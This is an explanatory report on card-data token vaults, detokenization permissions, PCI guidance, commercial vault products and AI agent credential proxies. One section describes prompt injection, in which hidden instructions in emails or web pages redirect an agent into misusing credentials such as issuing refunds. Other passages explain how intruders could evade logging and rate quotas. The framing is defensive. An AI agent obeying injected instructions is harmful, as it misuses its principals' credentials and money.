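# Token vaults as concentrated targets and the control of detokenization rights

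## What a token vault is and who may reverse a token

A token vault is a secure database that stores sensitive values, such as payment card numbers, and records which token replaces each one everywhere else. A shop can keep tokens in its billing software, put them in reports and pass them between programs, and someone who steals them still has no usable card number. Turning a token back into the real value is called detokenization, or a reveal. It can happen only through the vault, which holds the only copy of the mapping, according to *Token vault*, an explainer from the payments company Stripe. The safety of every stored card therefore depends largely on who may ask for real values and for how many records. Software companies now sell the same kind of vault for the passwords and keys that AI agents use.

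### One card number, out and back

The card number 5994 0059 0172 3383 is a sample from the *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011), published by the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for card data. The industry calls such a number a primary account number, or PAN. Its first six to eight digits identify the card network and the issuing bank, most of the rest identify the account, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors.

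A customer types the number into a checkout page, which sends it over an encrypted connection towards the vault. In the Council's four-step description, an application then passes the PAN to the tokenization system, along with information that authenticates the application. The system checks this information, and if the check fails, it stops and logs the failure. Otherwise it generates a token, or finds the one it already has for that card, and records the token and PAN together in the vault. Then it returns the token to the application. The Council's sample token for this card is 599400x18523mw4cw3383, which keeps the first six and last four digits and replaces the middle. Other tokens keep nothing of the original, and some copy the length and format of a real card number so that old databases will accept them.

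The shop can now go months without needing the PAN. Its systems use the token to bill a subscription, issue a refund or count repeat purchases. Counting repeat purchases requires a multi-use token, which is the same every time a card is used, because a single-use token stands for only one transaction.

Eventually a charge has to go to the bank, and the bank wants a card number. In Stripe's account the payment provider then sends the vault a detokenization request. The Council's example of such a request also has four steps:

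1. The requesting application sends the token, with its authentication information, to the tokenization system.
2. The system verifies that information. If the check fails, the request fails and the system logs it.
3. The system looks in the vault for a record that matches the token and retrieves the PAN. If no such token exists, the request fails and the system logs that too.
4. The system returns the PAN to the application.

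Step 2 checks only the caller's identity, and step 3 checks that the token is real. No step checks whether the caller is authorized to get that particular card number, so a vault that followed only these four steps would give any recognised application the card number for any token it could supply. The Council offers the sequence as one possible design, and it says separately in the guidelines that only "specifically authorized individuals, applications, and/or systems" should be able to get a PAN for a token. A caller's scope is the set of records it may reveal or use. Standing access is permission to do so that remains on even when no payment is waiting.

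The four steps have a similar gap in logging. They mention a log entry only for failed requests, but a thief with working credentials makes successful ones. To catch that thief, an operator has to follow the Council's separate instruction to log all access to the system and watch for irregular requests.

### What pooling buys and what it costs

Without a vault, card numbers accumulate in billing, refunds, customer support and reporting, and in the backups of each, and every copy can be stolen. The PCI Security Standards Council's principle is "If you don't need it, don't store it!" Tokenization lets a business apply this by keeping card numbers only at the point of capture and in the vault.

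Businesses also have a financial reason to keep card data on fewer systems. The Council's main rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), applies to systems that hold card data and to systems connected to them, so having fewer such systems reduces the work of compliance. Stripe notes that a business that never handles PANs on its own systems can often fill in a much shorter self-assessment questionnaire.

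Stripe also states without qualification that systems which handle only tokens fall outside the assessed environment. The Council says such systems may fall outside if the business has isolated them from the vault, they cannot submit detokenization requests, and they hold no credentials for logging in to the vault. The Council's version is safer to work from, because an attacker who breaks into a reporting server that stores only tokens can still get card numbers if a configuration file on the server contains a working vault password.

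Pooling puts all the data in one store. The Council writes that because the vault contains both PANs and tokens, it "often presents the most attractive target for attackers", and that a breach of it could compromise the entire tokenization system. The Council adds that a vault may warrant controls beyond those in the PCI DSS.

A vault concentrates permissions as well as data, and the concentration of permissions is easier to overlook. Suppose twelve systems each held a different 100,000 card numbers, so that a break-in at any one of them exposed 100,000 cards. After the move to a vault, eleven of the systems have only tokens and no right to reverse them, so a break-in at any of those exposes no card numbers. If the twelfth can reveal any record, a break-in there exposes 1.2 million. Whether the business is better off depends on how many applications can reverse tokens, how many records each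 can reveal, and how quickly it can reveal them before somebody stops it.

### Four ways to lose the contents

An intruder can copy the vault's data, steal the key that encrypts it, use valid credentials to call the interface that reveals the original values, or use a token without learning the value behind it. Encryption at rest, which makes stored data unreadable without a key, protects against only the first of these attacks.

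How well encryption protects against copying depends on the kind of encryption. The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) describes making stored PANs unreadable as a second line of defence if an intruder gets past the main access controls through a vulnerability or a misconfiguration. Encrypting individual fields or columns provides this defence, since a copied table is unreadable without the key. Encrypting the whole disk mostly does not, because the machine unlocks the disk when it starts, and anyone with a valid user account can then read the data in clear. Disk encryption does help if somebody steals the disk, and since 31 March 2025 the Council has accepted it as the sole protection only on removable media.

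Whoever steals both the data and the key can read everything that the key protects. Operators often encrypt records under many separate data keys and then encrypt those keys under a master key, or key-encryption key. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that one master key may open many data keys. It therefore wants as few people as possible to have access to keys, master keys to be stored apart from the keys they protect, and at least two people to be involved whenever staff handle an unencrypted key by hand. It also advises makers of tokenization products to protect keys with a secure cryptographic device, such as a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that uses keys without releasing them. Some products keep no table and instead compute each token from the card number with a key, an approach described in the Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines*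 (2015). In these products, the key replaces the store as the concentrated target.

An intruder who calls the reveal interface needs neither the database nor the key, because the vault does the decrypting. KeyBank's *Show card PAN* describes a single web request that carries a card's identifier and an access token and returns the full card number, security code and expiry date. KeyBank requires anyone who uses the interface to comply with PCI DSS, but that condition applies to the customer's organisation as a whole, and a request sent by a thief from inside a compliant customer's server looks like any other. Restricting the caller's scope, capping the rate of requests and monitoring them can limit the loss. The Council notes that some tokenization systems can slow down or reject abnormal requests.

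Some tokens can start a payment directly, so a thief can spend money with them without ever seeing the PAN. Even a perfectly guarded detokenization interface does not prevent this. In its guidelines, the Council warns that these "high-value tokens" may be worth as much to an attacker as the card data they replace, and it asks for extra controls to detect and prevent fraud.

### Revealing a value and using it

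The third and fourth routes abuse different permissions. The right to reveal lets a caller receive the real value behind a token. The right to use lets a caller have the vault, or a proxy in front of it, act with the real value without showing it to the caller.

KeyBank's interface grants the right to reveal. Stripe's *Forward card details to third-party API endpoints* illustrates the right to use. Suppose a business has saved a customer's card with Stripe and wants to charge it through a different payment processor. The business writes the payment request that the other processor expects, leaves the card fields blank, and sends it to Stripe with the saved card's ID and the processor's address. Stripe fills in the number from its vault, forwards the request, redacts the card data it can identify in the response, and returns the rest to the business. In the record the business receives, the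 card number appears as 424242******4242, so the charge goes through without the business ever holding the full number.

The right to use a card number can come close to the right to reveal it. Under Stripe's *Forward card details to your own token vault*, the same service will send the card number to a vault that the business runs itself. Only the address in the request changes, but the business now has the PAN. Stripe therefore requires proof, renewed every year, that the receiving vault complies with the PCI rules, and one fixed address that does not vary between requests. For outside processors, it keeps a list of the endpoints it supports. A right to use is a real restriction only while someone other than the caller decides where the card number may go, because a caller free to choose any address could choose its own.

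The API-key example comes from Infisical, a company whose software stores secrets for other programs. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to prove whose account it is acting for. Infisical's design for AI agents splits the two rights into separate permissions. An identity with "Read Value" on a key receives the key itself. An identity with "Proxy" can send requests through an intermediary, which adds the key before forwarding them to the service. An agent with only "Proxy" never receives the key, so it cannot print it, email it or leave it in a log file.

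Withdrawing the right to use a key is also more effective than withdrawing the right to reveal it. Infisical's proxy rechecks each active agent's permissions every 60 seconds by default, so an administrator who withdraws the right to use a key cuts the agent off within about a minute. Withdrawing the right to reveal doesn't affect values the caller has already received, so a revealed key keeps working from anywhere until someone notices and replaces it.

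### The same arrangement for AI agents

An agent credential proxy, or broker, is an intermediary of this kind. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, and it may read web pages, files and messages written by strangers. Hidden instructions in that material can redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, so any key it holds is at risk. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's environment and running a proxy outside it. The agent holds a placeholder in place of the credential. In the example from Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the agent calls Stripe's API without a real key, the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, and Stripe receives an ordinary authenticated call. Infisical's current product for this is Agent Vault, and Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy for agents that run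 in its sandboxes.

Anthropic counts it as a benefit that credentials sit in one secure place instead of with each agent. As with a card vault, this also concentrates the risk in that place. In Infisical's Agent Proxy design, agents can only use the credentials, but the proxy has to fetch the real values, so its identity needs permission to read every secret that any of its agents relies on. The ready-made role for the proxy grants read access to all secret values across every environment in a project, unless an administrator writes a narrower one. An intruder who takes over one agent can misuse the services open to that agent, while one who takes over the proxy can read the keys for all the agents.

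A placeholder also does not prevent misuse by the agent that holds it. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that prompt injection can cause an agent to misuse credentials it obtained legitimately. If a malicious email leads an agent to issue a refund through the proxy, the proxy attaches the real key as it would to any other permitted request.

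## What Visa and the PCI Council ask of detokenization

Card companies wrote rules for reversing tokens well before anyone sold vaults for AI agents. Visa published advice on encrypting card data in October 2009, and businesses asked for more detail about tokens. Visa (2010) responded on 14 July 2010 with best practices for tokenization. The PCI Security Standards Council followed with guidelines for businesses in 2011 and for makers of tokenization products in 2015. Visa and the Council both divide tokenization into generating tokens, mapping them to PANs (which includes detokenization), storing tokens and PANs in a vault, and managing the keys.

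### Visa's warning from its investigations

Visa based its advice partly on forensic investigations of data thefts. Eduardo Perez, then Visa's head of global payment system security, said the investigations had found common mistakes in how businesses set up tokenization. He gave the example of businesses that had not monitored for faults or unusual activity, so an intruder could "manipulate the tokenization system undetected".

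Visa's announcement shows that by 2010 the company knew of intruders who had got into tokenization systems and worked there unnoticed. Perez described a lack of monitoring, which better encryption would not have fixed. Visa named no victims and gave no count of cases, and "manipulate" could mean requesting PANs, altering the table that links them to tokens, or something else. We therefore can't tell from the statement how often thieves had emptied a vault through its own interface.

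Visa also listed managing historical data among the areas where businesses had gone wrong. A business that installs a vault may still have years of card numbers in old databases, and a thief who finds them doesn't need to reverse a token. In 2011, the PCI Security Standards Council said that before a business treats a system as holding only tokens, it should examine the system and confirm that every trace of earlier card data is gone.

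### The 2011 guidelines: preferably, the shop cannot reverse a token

In 2011, the Council advised businesses that want as little exposure to card data as possible to choose a system that never returns the PAN to the merchant. The provider issues a token, and the merchant uses it for refunds, loyalty tracking and chargebacks (disputed payments that the bank reverses). A thief who takes over every computer at the merchant finds no interface for revealing PANs. The provider can still look them up, so this arrangement moves the right to reveal PANs from the merchant to the provider.

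Some businesses need the original card number back. The Council says the provider should return PANs only with the customer's express permission, and the customer should acknowledge how this may change its own duties under the PCI DSS. Those duties grow because any system that can exchange a token for a PAN must be in an environment that complies with the standard.

In the Council's four-step example of a detokenization request, described in the previous section, no step checks whether the caller may have that particular card. The same guidelines cover this check elsewhere, in a list of points about authentication. One point is authorization, which the Council defines as verifying that an authenticated caller may submit a request, reach a particular resource such as data, or perform a particular activity. Another is termination, the ability to cut off a caller such as a retired server or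 a former employee. A vault built to this list could restrict each caller to certain records, but the Council asks only that businesses give these points "consideration" and does not say how narrow a caller's scope should be.

On monitoring, the Council repeated Visa's concern almost word for word. It said the system should detect malfunctions, anomalies and suspicious behaviour that may indicate irregular token-to-PAN requests, and alert staff. The merchant should also regularly review the logs of its own dealings with the tokenization system. The Council noted that "some" systems can be configured to slow down or reject abnormal requests, but did not ask for this. An automatic limit can curb a theft before anyone has read an alert and acted on it.

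The Council also wants businesses to plan for a break-in, and it suggests three possible responses:

- Rejecting detokenization requests from systems that may be compromised cuts off an intruder who is using a genuine caller's credentials.
- Reissuing tokens makes a stolen list of old tokens useless, provided the vault stops accepting them.
- Re-encrypting the stored PANs under new keys helps if an intruder has taken a key but has not yet copied the data.

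None of these recovers a PAN that the vault has already handed over.

The analyst firm Securosis spent almost two weeks on the 2011 guidelines and judged them "sorely lacking in actual guidance". Its main complaint was that merchants still could not tell which of their systems the PCI DSS covered. The criticism also applies to detokenization, because the guidelines don't specify how many PANs one application should be able to retrieve in a day.

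### Tokens that can start a payment

Everything above concerns theft of the card number, but some tokens can themselves be used to start a payment. If an intruder takes over a subscription business's billing server, they can submit charges against its stored tokens. The payment provider looks up each PAN and sends it to the bank, as it would for a genuine renewal. The intruder never receives a PAN, and monitoring for irregular token-to-PAN requests may not detect the fraud. Denying the server the right to retrieve PANs would not prevent these charges, because it could still use the tokens to start payments.

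The Council wants extra fraud controls for these tokens but does not list them. It says that such a token might fall under the PCI DSS even if nobody can turn it back into a PAN. For specific requirements, it refers merchants to the card brands or to their acquirer, the bank that handles their card payments.

How strictly compliance is checked depends on who issued the token. The 2011 and 2015 guidelines cover "acquiring tokens", which a merchant, its acquirer or its service provider creates after the customer presents a card. Payment Tokens are a separate type, issued by providers designated by EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Which types of tokens are addressed by the PCI SSC tokenization documents?* explains that Payment Token providers have their own standard in addition to the PCI DSS, and that card brands may require an assessment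 against it. Acquiring tokens have only guidelines, although the Council says they may also be used in authorizing a payment, including charges to a card that a shop keeps on file. A subscription business's stored tokens can therefore be worth money to a thief without falling under the additional standard.

### The 2015 product guidelines, clause by clause

In 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance for companies that build tokenization products and laboratories that might test them. Most clauses come with a test. Clauses marked GT apply to every product, and those marked RN apply to products that look up the PAN in a vault.

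Under **GT 4**, knowing many tokens and the PANs behind them, for example from a partial theft, should not help anyone work out another PAN from its token. In an annex, the Council states this goal more exactly with two hypothetical attackers. The first has only a collection of tokens. The second can choose any PAN and see its token, or choose any token and see its PAN, as often as they like. Both then receive a token that neither has seen before. If the product is sound, the second attacker is no better than the first at guessing any digit of the PAN behind that token.

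Revealing 5,000 cards therefore doesn't help an intruder work out the next one, which takes another request to the vault. As long as the data and keys are secure, the number of cards stolen through the reveal interface equals the number of requests the vault fulfills. Most of the clauses that follow affect that number.

Under GT 6, the clause on monitoring, the vendor documents what normal requests look like, and the product has rules that log departures from this and alert staff. An evaluator then tries to trigger the rules. The tests should cover every documented error condition, malformed input and "frequency threshold triggers", meaning bursts of requests large enough to raise an alarm, though the evaluator may substitute other tests that suit the product's design. A product that passed would have addressed the failure Visa described if the thief made requests fast enough to cross the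 threshold, but slower requests would look normal. GT 6 also covers only detection, logging and alerts, so a product could satisfy it and still keep answering suspicious requests until someone acted on the alert.

Under GT 10.1, every mapping request should pass through an evaluated API, the interface through which programs call the vault, so that the same access rules apply each time. The evaluator compares the interfaces that exist with those the vendor has documented. This would catch a forgotten maintenance interface that returned PANs without checking permissions. GT 9.1 adds integrity checks on critical code such as the API's own, because an intruder who can rewrite that code could disable the permission check.

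Under **GT 10.2**, the product should log access and detokenization requests, and the evaluator should look for events that the log misses. GT 10.2.1 covers both successful and failed requests, which closes the logging gap in the Council's 2011 example. Logging doesn't prevent anyone from retrieving card numbers, but it lets investigators establish who retrieved which ones and when. For logging details, the Council refers vendors to PA-DSS, a payment-software standard it retired in October 2022.

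The log itself must not become another store of card numbers. The Council accepts a shortened PAN in the log if it shows only digits that the token also shows. Extra digits would make the full number easier to guess. The sample token in the previous section keeps the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, which leaves six unknown digits and a million possible combinations. The check digit rules out nine in ten of those, leaving 100,000. If the log showed the first eight digits and the last four, anyone who read it would have only four digits to find, and the check digit would cut the 10,000 combinations to 1,000. The Council's alternative is to keep the log so separate from the tokenization data that breaking into one does not give access to the other.

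Under **GT 10.3**, the product should support multi-factor authentication for every human user, including administrators, the vendor's maintenance staff and anyone who requests a PAN. This requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical key, so two passwords don't count. The product should not fall back to a single factor when something fails. A stolen password alone would then not open the vault. The word "support" leaves a gap, because a customer can leave the feature turned off.

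Programs cannot tap a physical key, so the Council's **GT 10.4** covers mutual authentication for them. The application and the vault prove their identities to each other, for example with digital certificates. The vault refuses detokenization requests from unregistered machines. A fake vault also fails authentication, so it can't collect the PANs that shops send to be tokenized. But an intruder who controls the genuine application server can use its certificate, and the vault can't detect the intruder from the certificate.

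**RN 2B** calls for role-based access control on detokenization. The operator defines roles by job function and gives people only the roles they need. A reporting analyst could then have a valid login but be unable to retrieve card numbers. The Council's examples of roles are system administrator, security administrator and key administrator, all of which are broad. The clause doesn't require operators to limit a role to certain records, so a refunds clerk who needs 40 cards a day could hold a role that reaches all 1.2 million. Role-based access therefore reduces the number of people and accounts worth attacking, but not necessarily the number of cards an attacker could take through each one.

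**RN 1D** addresses pooling across customers. If a product uses several vaults, for example to keep merchants apart, each should be statistically independent of the others. The clause does not tell providers to give every customer a separate vault. In the stronger explanatory text beside it, the Council warns that using the same vault for several customers "increases the potential to compromise all customers serviced". For products that compute tokens with a key, the Council similarly recommends that each merchant's key be independent of the others.

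With independent vaults, a card used at two shops has two unrelated tokens, and a thief who steals the table from one shop's vault cannot use it to read the other shop's tokens. How well this limits a real break-in depends on matters RN 1D does not cover. If one administrator's account opens all the vaults, or one master key protects them all, an intruder who obtains that account or key can still reach every customer's cards.

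### No numeric limit and no validation programme

Neither Visa's announcement nor the Council's two sets of guidelines sets a numeric limit on detokenization, whether per minute, per day, or as a share of the vault that one caller may retrieve before the system stops it. Under GT 6 the vendor chooses its own alarm threshold, so an evaluator could confirm that the alarm works even if it sounds only after most of the card numbers have been retrieved. In practice, limits come from the products, which the next section covers.

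The Council could have asked each operator to limit each caller's detokenization volume, with a temporary exception for migrations, but it did not. There is a reasonable case against setting the same limit for every caller, because legitimate uses need very different volumes. The Council's examples include fraud investigations, follow-on transactions and acquirers' checks for money laundering. Changing suppliers can need the largest volume of all. Under GT 11, converting one system's tokens into those of an independent system should go through the PAN, so a business that moves all its tokens this way has to detokenize every card it keeps. A limit that suited a fraud investigator would make that move impossible.

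The guidelines are also not binding. In the same answer about token types, the Council describes the 2015 document as guidance only, with no programme or validation attached, and the 2011 one as general guidance. A vendor may have a laboratory test its product against the 2015 clauses, and a buyer may include them in a request for proposals, as the Council suggests. Unless a contract requires compliance, a vendor can ignore RN 2B or GT 6 without breaking any rule in that document.

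### What the current standard makes binding

Card companies enforce the PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still the published version when the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The Council states there that its information supplements do not replace or extend the standard, so its tokenization guidelines add no requirements. The card brands and acquirers, not the Council, decide who must comply and who must prove it. *PCI Requirement 7*, by the compliance assessor SecurityMetrics, lists fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

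Requirement 7.2.6, reproduced in WithPCI's *7.2.6 All user access to query repositories of stored cardholder data*, is the main rule for people who want to query stored card data. They must use an application or another programmatic method that limits their actions according to their role and the least privilege they need. Only the administrators responsible for the store may query it directly, so an ordinary employee may not open the vault's database and copy the table.

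Most detokenization requests come from programs, but 7.2.6 applies only to human users. According to myctrl.tools' *7.2.6 All user access to query repositories of stored cardholder data*, the rules for application and system accounts are in 7.2.5, 7.2.5.1 and 8.6.1 to 8.6.3. WithPCI summarizes 7.2.5 as covering how operators assign and manage these accounts' privileges, and 7.2.5.1 as requiring operators to review those privileges. The principle behind all of Requirement 7.2 is again least privilege. An assessor could cite it against a refunds program that can reveal every card in the vault, but would have to argue from the principle because the guidelines give no figure.

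Requirement 10.2.1.1 requires audit logs to capture all individual user access to cardholder data, as quoted in WithPCI's *10.2.1.1 Audit logs capture all individual user access to cardholder data*. Successful reveals by human users must therefore be logged. The title of Requirement 10 is broader and covers logging and monitoring all access to system components and cardholder data.

According to SecurityMetrics, PCI DSS now requires multi-factor authentication for all access to the cardholder data environment, the part of a business that handles card data, and not just for remote access. SecurityMetrics' *Updates to PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024) describes an exception, clarified in the 2024 revision, for accounts that log in from elsewhere on the network using only phishing-resistant methods.

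Under another binding rule, businesses may not keep a card's security code, PIN or full magnetic-stripe data after a payment has been authorized, even in encrypted form. The Council makes an exception for card issuers and companies that support them. A thief who detokenizes a record from a merchant's vault should therefore get the card number and perhaps the name and expiry date, but not the security code that many online shops ask for.

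The rules on separating customers have a large exception. Appendix A1 of the standard applies to multi-tenant providers, whose customers share systems. Under WithPCI's *A1.1 Multi-tenant service providers protect and separate all customer environments and data*, each customer must be able to access only its own card data. According to WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*, these providers have also had to confirm the separation at least every six months since 31 March 2025 through penetration testing, in which testers attack the system.

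A hosted token vault may not count as multi-tenant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* excludes a provider that runs one shared system for everybody, controls the equipment and every login itself, and lets no customer see another's data. A vault that many merchants use through one API reasonably fits this description. An excluded provider must still meet every other applicable PCI DSS requirement, but it does not have to test every six months whether one merchant's credentials can reach another merchant's cards. A provider that a card brand considers eligible can also assess its own compliance, using the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance* (2025).

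## How commercial data vaults grant, log and limit reveals

Under the card rules, each operator decides how many records a caller may reveal and how fast, and sets those limits in the product it buys. HashiCorp Vault is general software for storing secrets, and its Transform engine adds tokenization. Basis Theory and Skyflow sell hosted vaults for card numbers and personal data. All three let an operator show one caller a full value and another only part of it. Their documentation describes the available settings but doesn't show which ones customers use.

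### Full values, partial values and no values

HashiCorp Vault gives every operation its own path, and the operator writes policies listing the paths each caller may use. In HashiCorp's *Data tokenization with transform secrets engine*, a role called mobile-pay has separate paths for turning a card number into a token, turning the token back into the card number, checking that a token is valid, and reading notes stored with it. A checkout server whose policy lists only the first path can create tokens but cannot reverse them. A thief who takes over that server can copy the card numbers customers enter during the break-in, but cannot fetch any that the vault already holds.

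The same mechanism can restrict a caller to part of a value. HashiCorp's *Transform sensitive data with Vault* defines a "last-four" output for US Social Security numbers and includes a policy that permits only the path for that output. A caller with this policy can get the last four digits, but a request for the full number returns "permission denied".

Partial output works only with format-preserving encryption, which encrypts a number into another number of the same length, according to HashiCorp's *Transform secrets engine (API)*. Under HashiCorp's true tokenization, the token has no mathematical relation to the card number, and HashiCorp's *Transform secrets engine* says that decoding such a token returns the whole original value. An operator who wants both unrelated tokens and partial reveals could store the last four digits in the notes, which have their own path, though HashiCorp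 intends that field for non-sensitive data.

Each program that connects to Basis Theory is an "application" with its own API key, and each token is stored in a folder called a container. Basis Theory's *Access Controls* describes rules that specify a container, the permitted operations, and one of three treatments of the data. "Reveal" returns the real value, "mask" returns a partly hidden version, and "redact" leaves the data out. In one example, a single application receives employees' records in full, government users' records redacted, and other users' records masked.

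Basis Theory applies the first rule that matches a request and ignores the rest. If no rule matches, it denies the request. If an administrator gives a broad "reveal" rule for all users a higher priority than a narrow "redact" rule for government users, the narrow rule never takes effect. The application keeps working, so no error message exposes the mistake.

An administrator can also skip the rules and grant an application a plain permission. By default, this permission covers every token the business has stored in that environment, but reads return only masked data.

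Skyflow defines permissions by table column, in a language similar to SQL. In its example, users with a marketing role see names, email addresses and states in plain text, dates of birth masked, and Social Security numbers redacted. A policy can also filter by row. In another Skyflow example, a physician may view and edit only the medication column, and only for patients who live in California.

The products differ in how an operator narrows a caller's scope. In HashiCorp Vault, a caller allowed to decode under a role can decode any token made with that role's settings, so an operator who wants to separate access to European and American cards has to create different settings for each. Basis Theory suggests a container for each customer or class of data. Skyflow's row filters can limit access by any stored attribute, such as the patient's state. In all three products, callers normally have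 standing access, which lasts until someone revokes it.

### A support agent and a payment service

Suppose a telephone company stores its customers' card details in Basis Theory. A customer calls to ask which card the company charged, and a support agent opens the account.

1. The agent's screen asks the company's support server for the card. The server holds a token and no card number.
2. The server sends the token's ID to Basis Theory, along with the support application's API key.
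3. Basis Theory checks the key and finds the first rule that covers the token's container. The rule allows reading, with the "mask" treatment.
4. Basis Theory returns the number with only the last four digits visible, provided the company defined such a mask for the token. Otherwise it returns no card data.

The vault masks the data before it leaves, so a dishonest agent, or a thief who controls the support server, can collect only the last four digits. Skyflow describes the same arrangement for a bank, where the customer sees the whole card number and the support agent sees only four digits.

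Occasionally an agent needs the whole card number, perhaps to trace a payment with a bank. Basis Theory offers temporary grants called sessions for this. The agent's browser requests a session, and the company's server checks who the agent is and whether they may see this customer's card. The server then authorizes the session for that one token. By default the session expires after three minutes. A stolen session exposes one card for a few minutes, far less than a stolen API key that can reveal a whole container.

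Basis Theory warns that a valid session or a known token ID does not prove that the user is entitled to the record, and it leaves that check to the server of the company using the vault. If a programmer forgets the check, any agent can view any card's data. A thief who controls the server can authorize one session after another.

The telephone company's billing server, by contrast, charges each card once a month. Its application has the permission "token:use" but not "token:read". The server sends a payment request containing the token to Basis Theory's Proxy, which inserts the real number and forwards the request to the payment processor, as Stripe's forwarding service does. A thief who broke into the billing server could therefore submit false charges but could not compile a list of card numbers.

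That protection fails if the thief can change the settings. Basis Theory uses a separate kind of key to manage applications and proxies. A thief who stole one with broad permissions could create a new application that reveals everything, or send the Proxy's output to any server they chose. Basis Theory recommends that customers restrict these keys to listed internet addresses, up to ten entries per application, because a key without a list works from anywhere. The list blocks someone who finds a key in a leaked file, but not an intruder working from the company's own server, whose address is on the list.

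### What a useful log entry contains

After a theft, investigators want to know who asked for which record, when, from where, under what authority, and whether the vault supplied it. HashiCorp Vault records most of this. Its *Audit log entry schema* lists the caller's name and identity number, the policy that allowed the request, the time, the path and the client's address. A shared request number links each request to its response. Because the path includes any partial format, the entry also shows whether the caller received four digits or the full number.

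The log entry identifies whatever logged in to the vault, which may not be a person. If 40 support agents work through one server with one login, the vault logs all their requests under a single name, and the company needs the server's own log to find out which agent made a request. The logged address can also mislead, since HashiCorp notes that intermediate machines may hide the true client's address.

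Real values do not normally appear in the log. According to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, the software replaces most text values with a keyed hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input and key. An investigator cannot read a card number from the hash but can hash a known token and search the log for a match. By hashing all its stored tokens, a company could work out which customers to notify. HashiCorp warns that once someone disables a logging destination, nobody can compute matching hashes for its old entries, even after it is turned back on. A thief with administrator rights could therefore disable the destination, leaving the existing log intact but making it much harder to tell whose cards it describes.

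The schema has no field for the reason behind a request. However, an operator can configure HashiCorp Vault to record chosen request headers (labelled lines sent with a web request), and could have its programs put a support ticket or refund number in one. A thief could make up a number, but checking it against the company's real tickets would expose it.

Without such a comparison, a log of valid requests does not reveal misuse, because a request made with a stolen login has the same name, policy and path as one made by its owner. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* suggests alerts for the creation or use of an all-powerful administrator login, changes to the logging settings, and spikes in failed logins or refused requests. These are good signs that someone is trying to gain access, but a thief whose stolen login already has permission to reveal the data triggers none of them.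 HashiCorp's examples do not include an unusual number of successful reveals.

An operator has to build that alert from its own business records. If a refunds program revealed 9,000 cards on a day when the company issued 400 refunds, something is wrong, even if each log entry looks proper on its own. Small thefts are harder to find because twenty extra reveals among 400 could come from retries, corrections or an agent opening the wrong account.

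### When logging fails

A new HashiCorp Vault installation keeps no audit log until an administrator turns one on. After that, the software rejects any request it cannot record in at least one logging destination. A few administrative operations are exempt, but revealing a token is not.

When a vault refuses requests it cannot log, a full log disk also stops the refunds program that depends on it. For a vault, serving requests without logging them would be worse, because an intruder who could break the log could then take records unobserved. HashiCorp recommends running at least two logging destinations of different types and forwarding one copy to another system.

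A vault that logs to two destinations can still have an outage. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, which describes an earlier version of the software, the vault continues with the other destination if one fails outright, but if one accepts a connection and never finishes writing, all requests wait, even though the other is healthy.

The refusal rule also has a gap, because it applies only while at least one log destination is enabled. A vault with none, such as a new installation, serves requests without recording them. An intruder who can change the logging settings can therefore switch the log off rather than break it. The alert for changes to those settings may be the last entry the company receives, which is a good reason to send it to a machine the intruder does not control.

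### How many records a stolen credential can take

Scope, speed and response time together put a ceiling on a theft through the reveal interface:

**exposure = the smaller of (records in scope) and (permitted rate × time until stopped)**

If the operator of a vault of 10 million records cuts a thief off four hours after the first record is stolen, the thief has had 14,400 seconds, or 240 minutes, to steal records.

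| Permitted rate | Caller may reveal all 10 million | Caller may reveal 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 records a second | 720,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 records a minute | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With the whole vault in scope, the loss depends on the rate, and the slower cap limits it to 1,200 records. With a scope of 20,000 records, the thief can never take more than that. At 50 a second, the thief has all 20,000 in 6 minutes and 40 seconds, probably before anyone has opened the alert. Stopping the thief after two hours instead of four therefore doesn't reduce the loss, whereas at the same rate with the whole vault in scope, it halves the loss to 360,000.

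Under a rate cap, the number of records stolen depends on how long the theft lasts, including the time before anyone notices. At 5 records a minute, a thief with access to the full vault can take 216,000 records if the theft goes unnoticed for 30 days. A low cap therefore gives the operator more time, but the operator still needs a way to detect slow theft. A narrow scope limits which records a thief can take even if nobody detects the theft.

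The formula is based on records, while HashiCorp's quotas limit requests. HashiCorp Vault accepts a list of tokens in a single decoding request and returns all the real values. If a thief puts 100 tokens in each request, 50 requests a second reveal 5,000 records a second, enough to decode the whole vault in about 33 minutes. Even 5 requests a minute would reveal 120,000 records in four hours. An operator who relies on a quota also has to limit the size of each batch.

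A thief also needs tokens to submit. HashiCorp's decoding path does not list them, so a stolen login is of little use without a copy of the company's token database. This is often a weak obstacle, because a billing server that can reverse tokens usually sits beside a database full of them. The thief does not need tokens at all if the operator chose "exportable" storage, an optional mode for recovering everything in an emergency. Its export path returns tokens and real values together, by default up to 1,000 per call. Exporting ten million records takes 10,000 calls, or 200 seconds at 50 calls a second if the server keeps up. A quota that covers only the decoding path would not slow the export. HashiCorp strongly recommends the default mode, which has no export.

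### Several identities, one vault

If each caller has its own rate cap, a thief's total rate grows with the number of callers they control. Twenty stolen identities capped at 5 records a minute each can take 24,000 records in four hours. At 50 a second each, they can take 1,000 a second and empty the vault in under three hours. Controlling more callers gives the thief access to more records only if the callers' scopes differ. If all twenty share the same 20,000 records, the thief can reach only those, but if each has a separate 20,000, the thief can reach 400,000.

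HashiCorp's default setting makes request allowances even easier to multiply. *Resource quotas* explains that the software counts requests by internet address and that each server in a cluster keeps its own count. A thief who uses one stolen login from twenty addresses gets twenty allowances. If the thief can reach three servers in the cluster directly, each address may get three.

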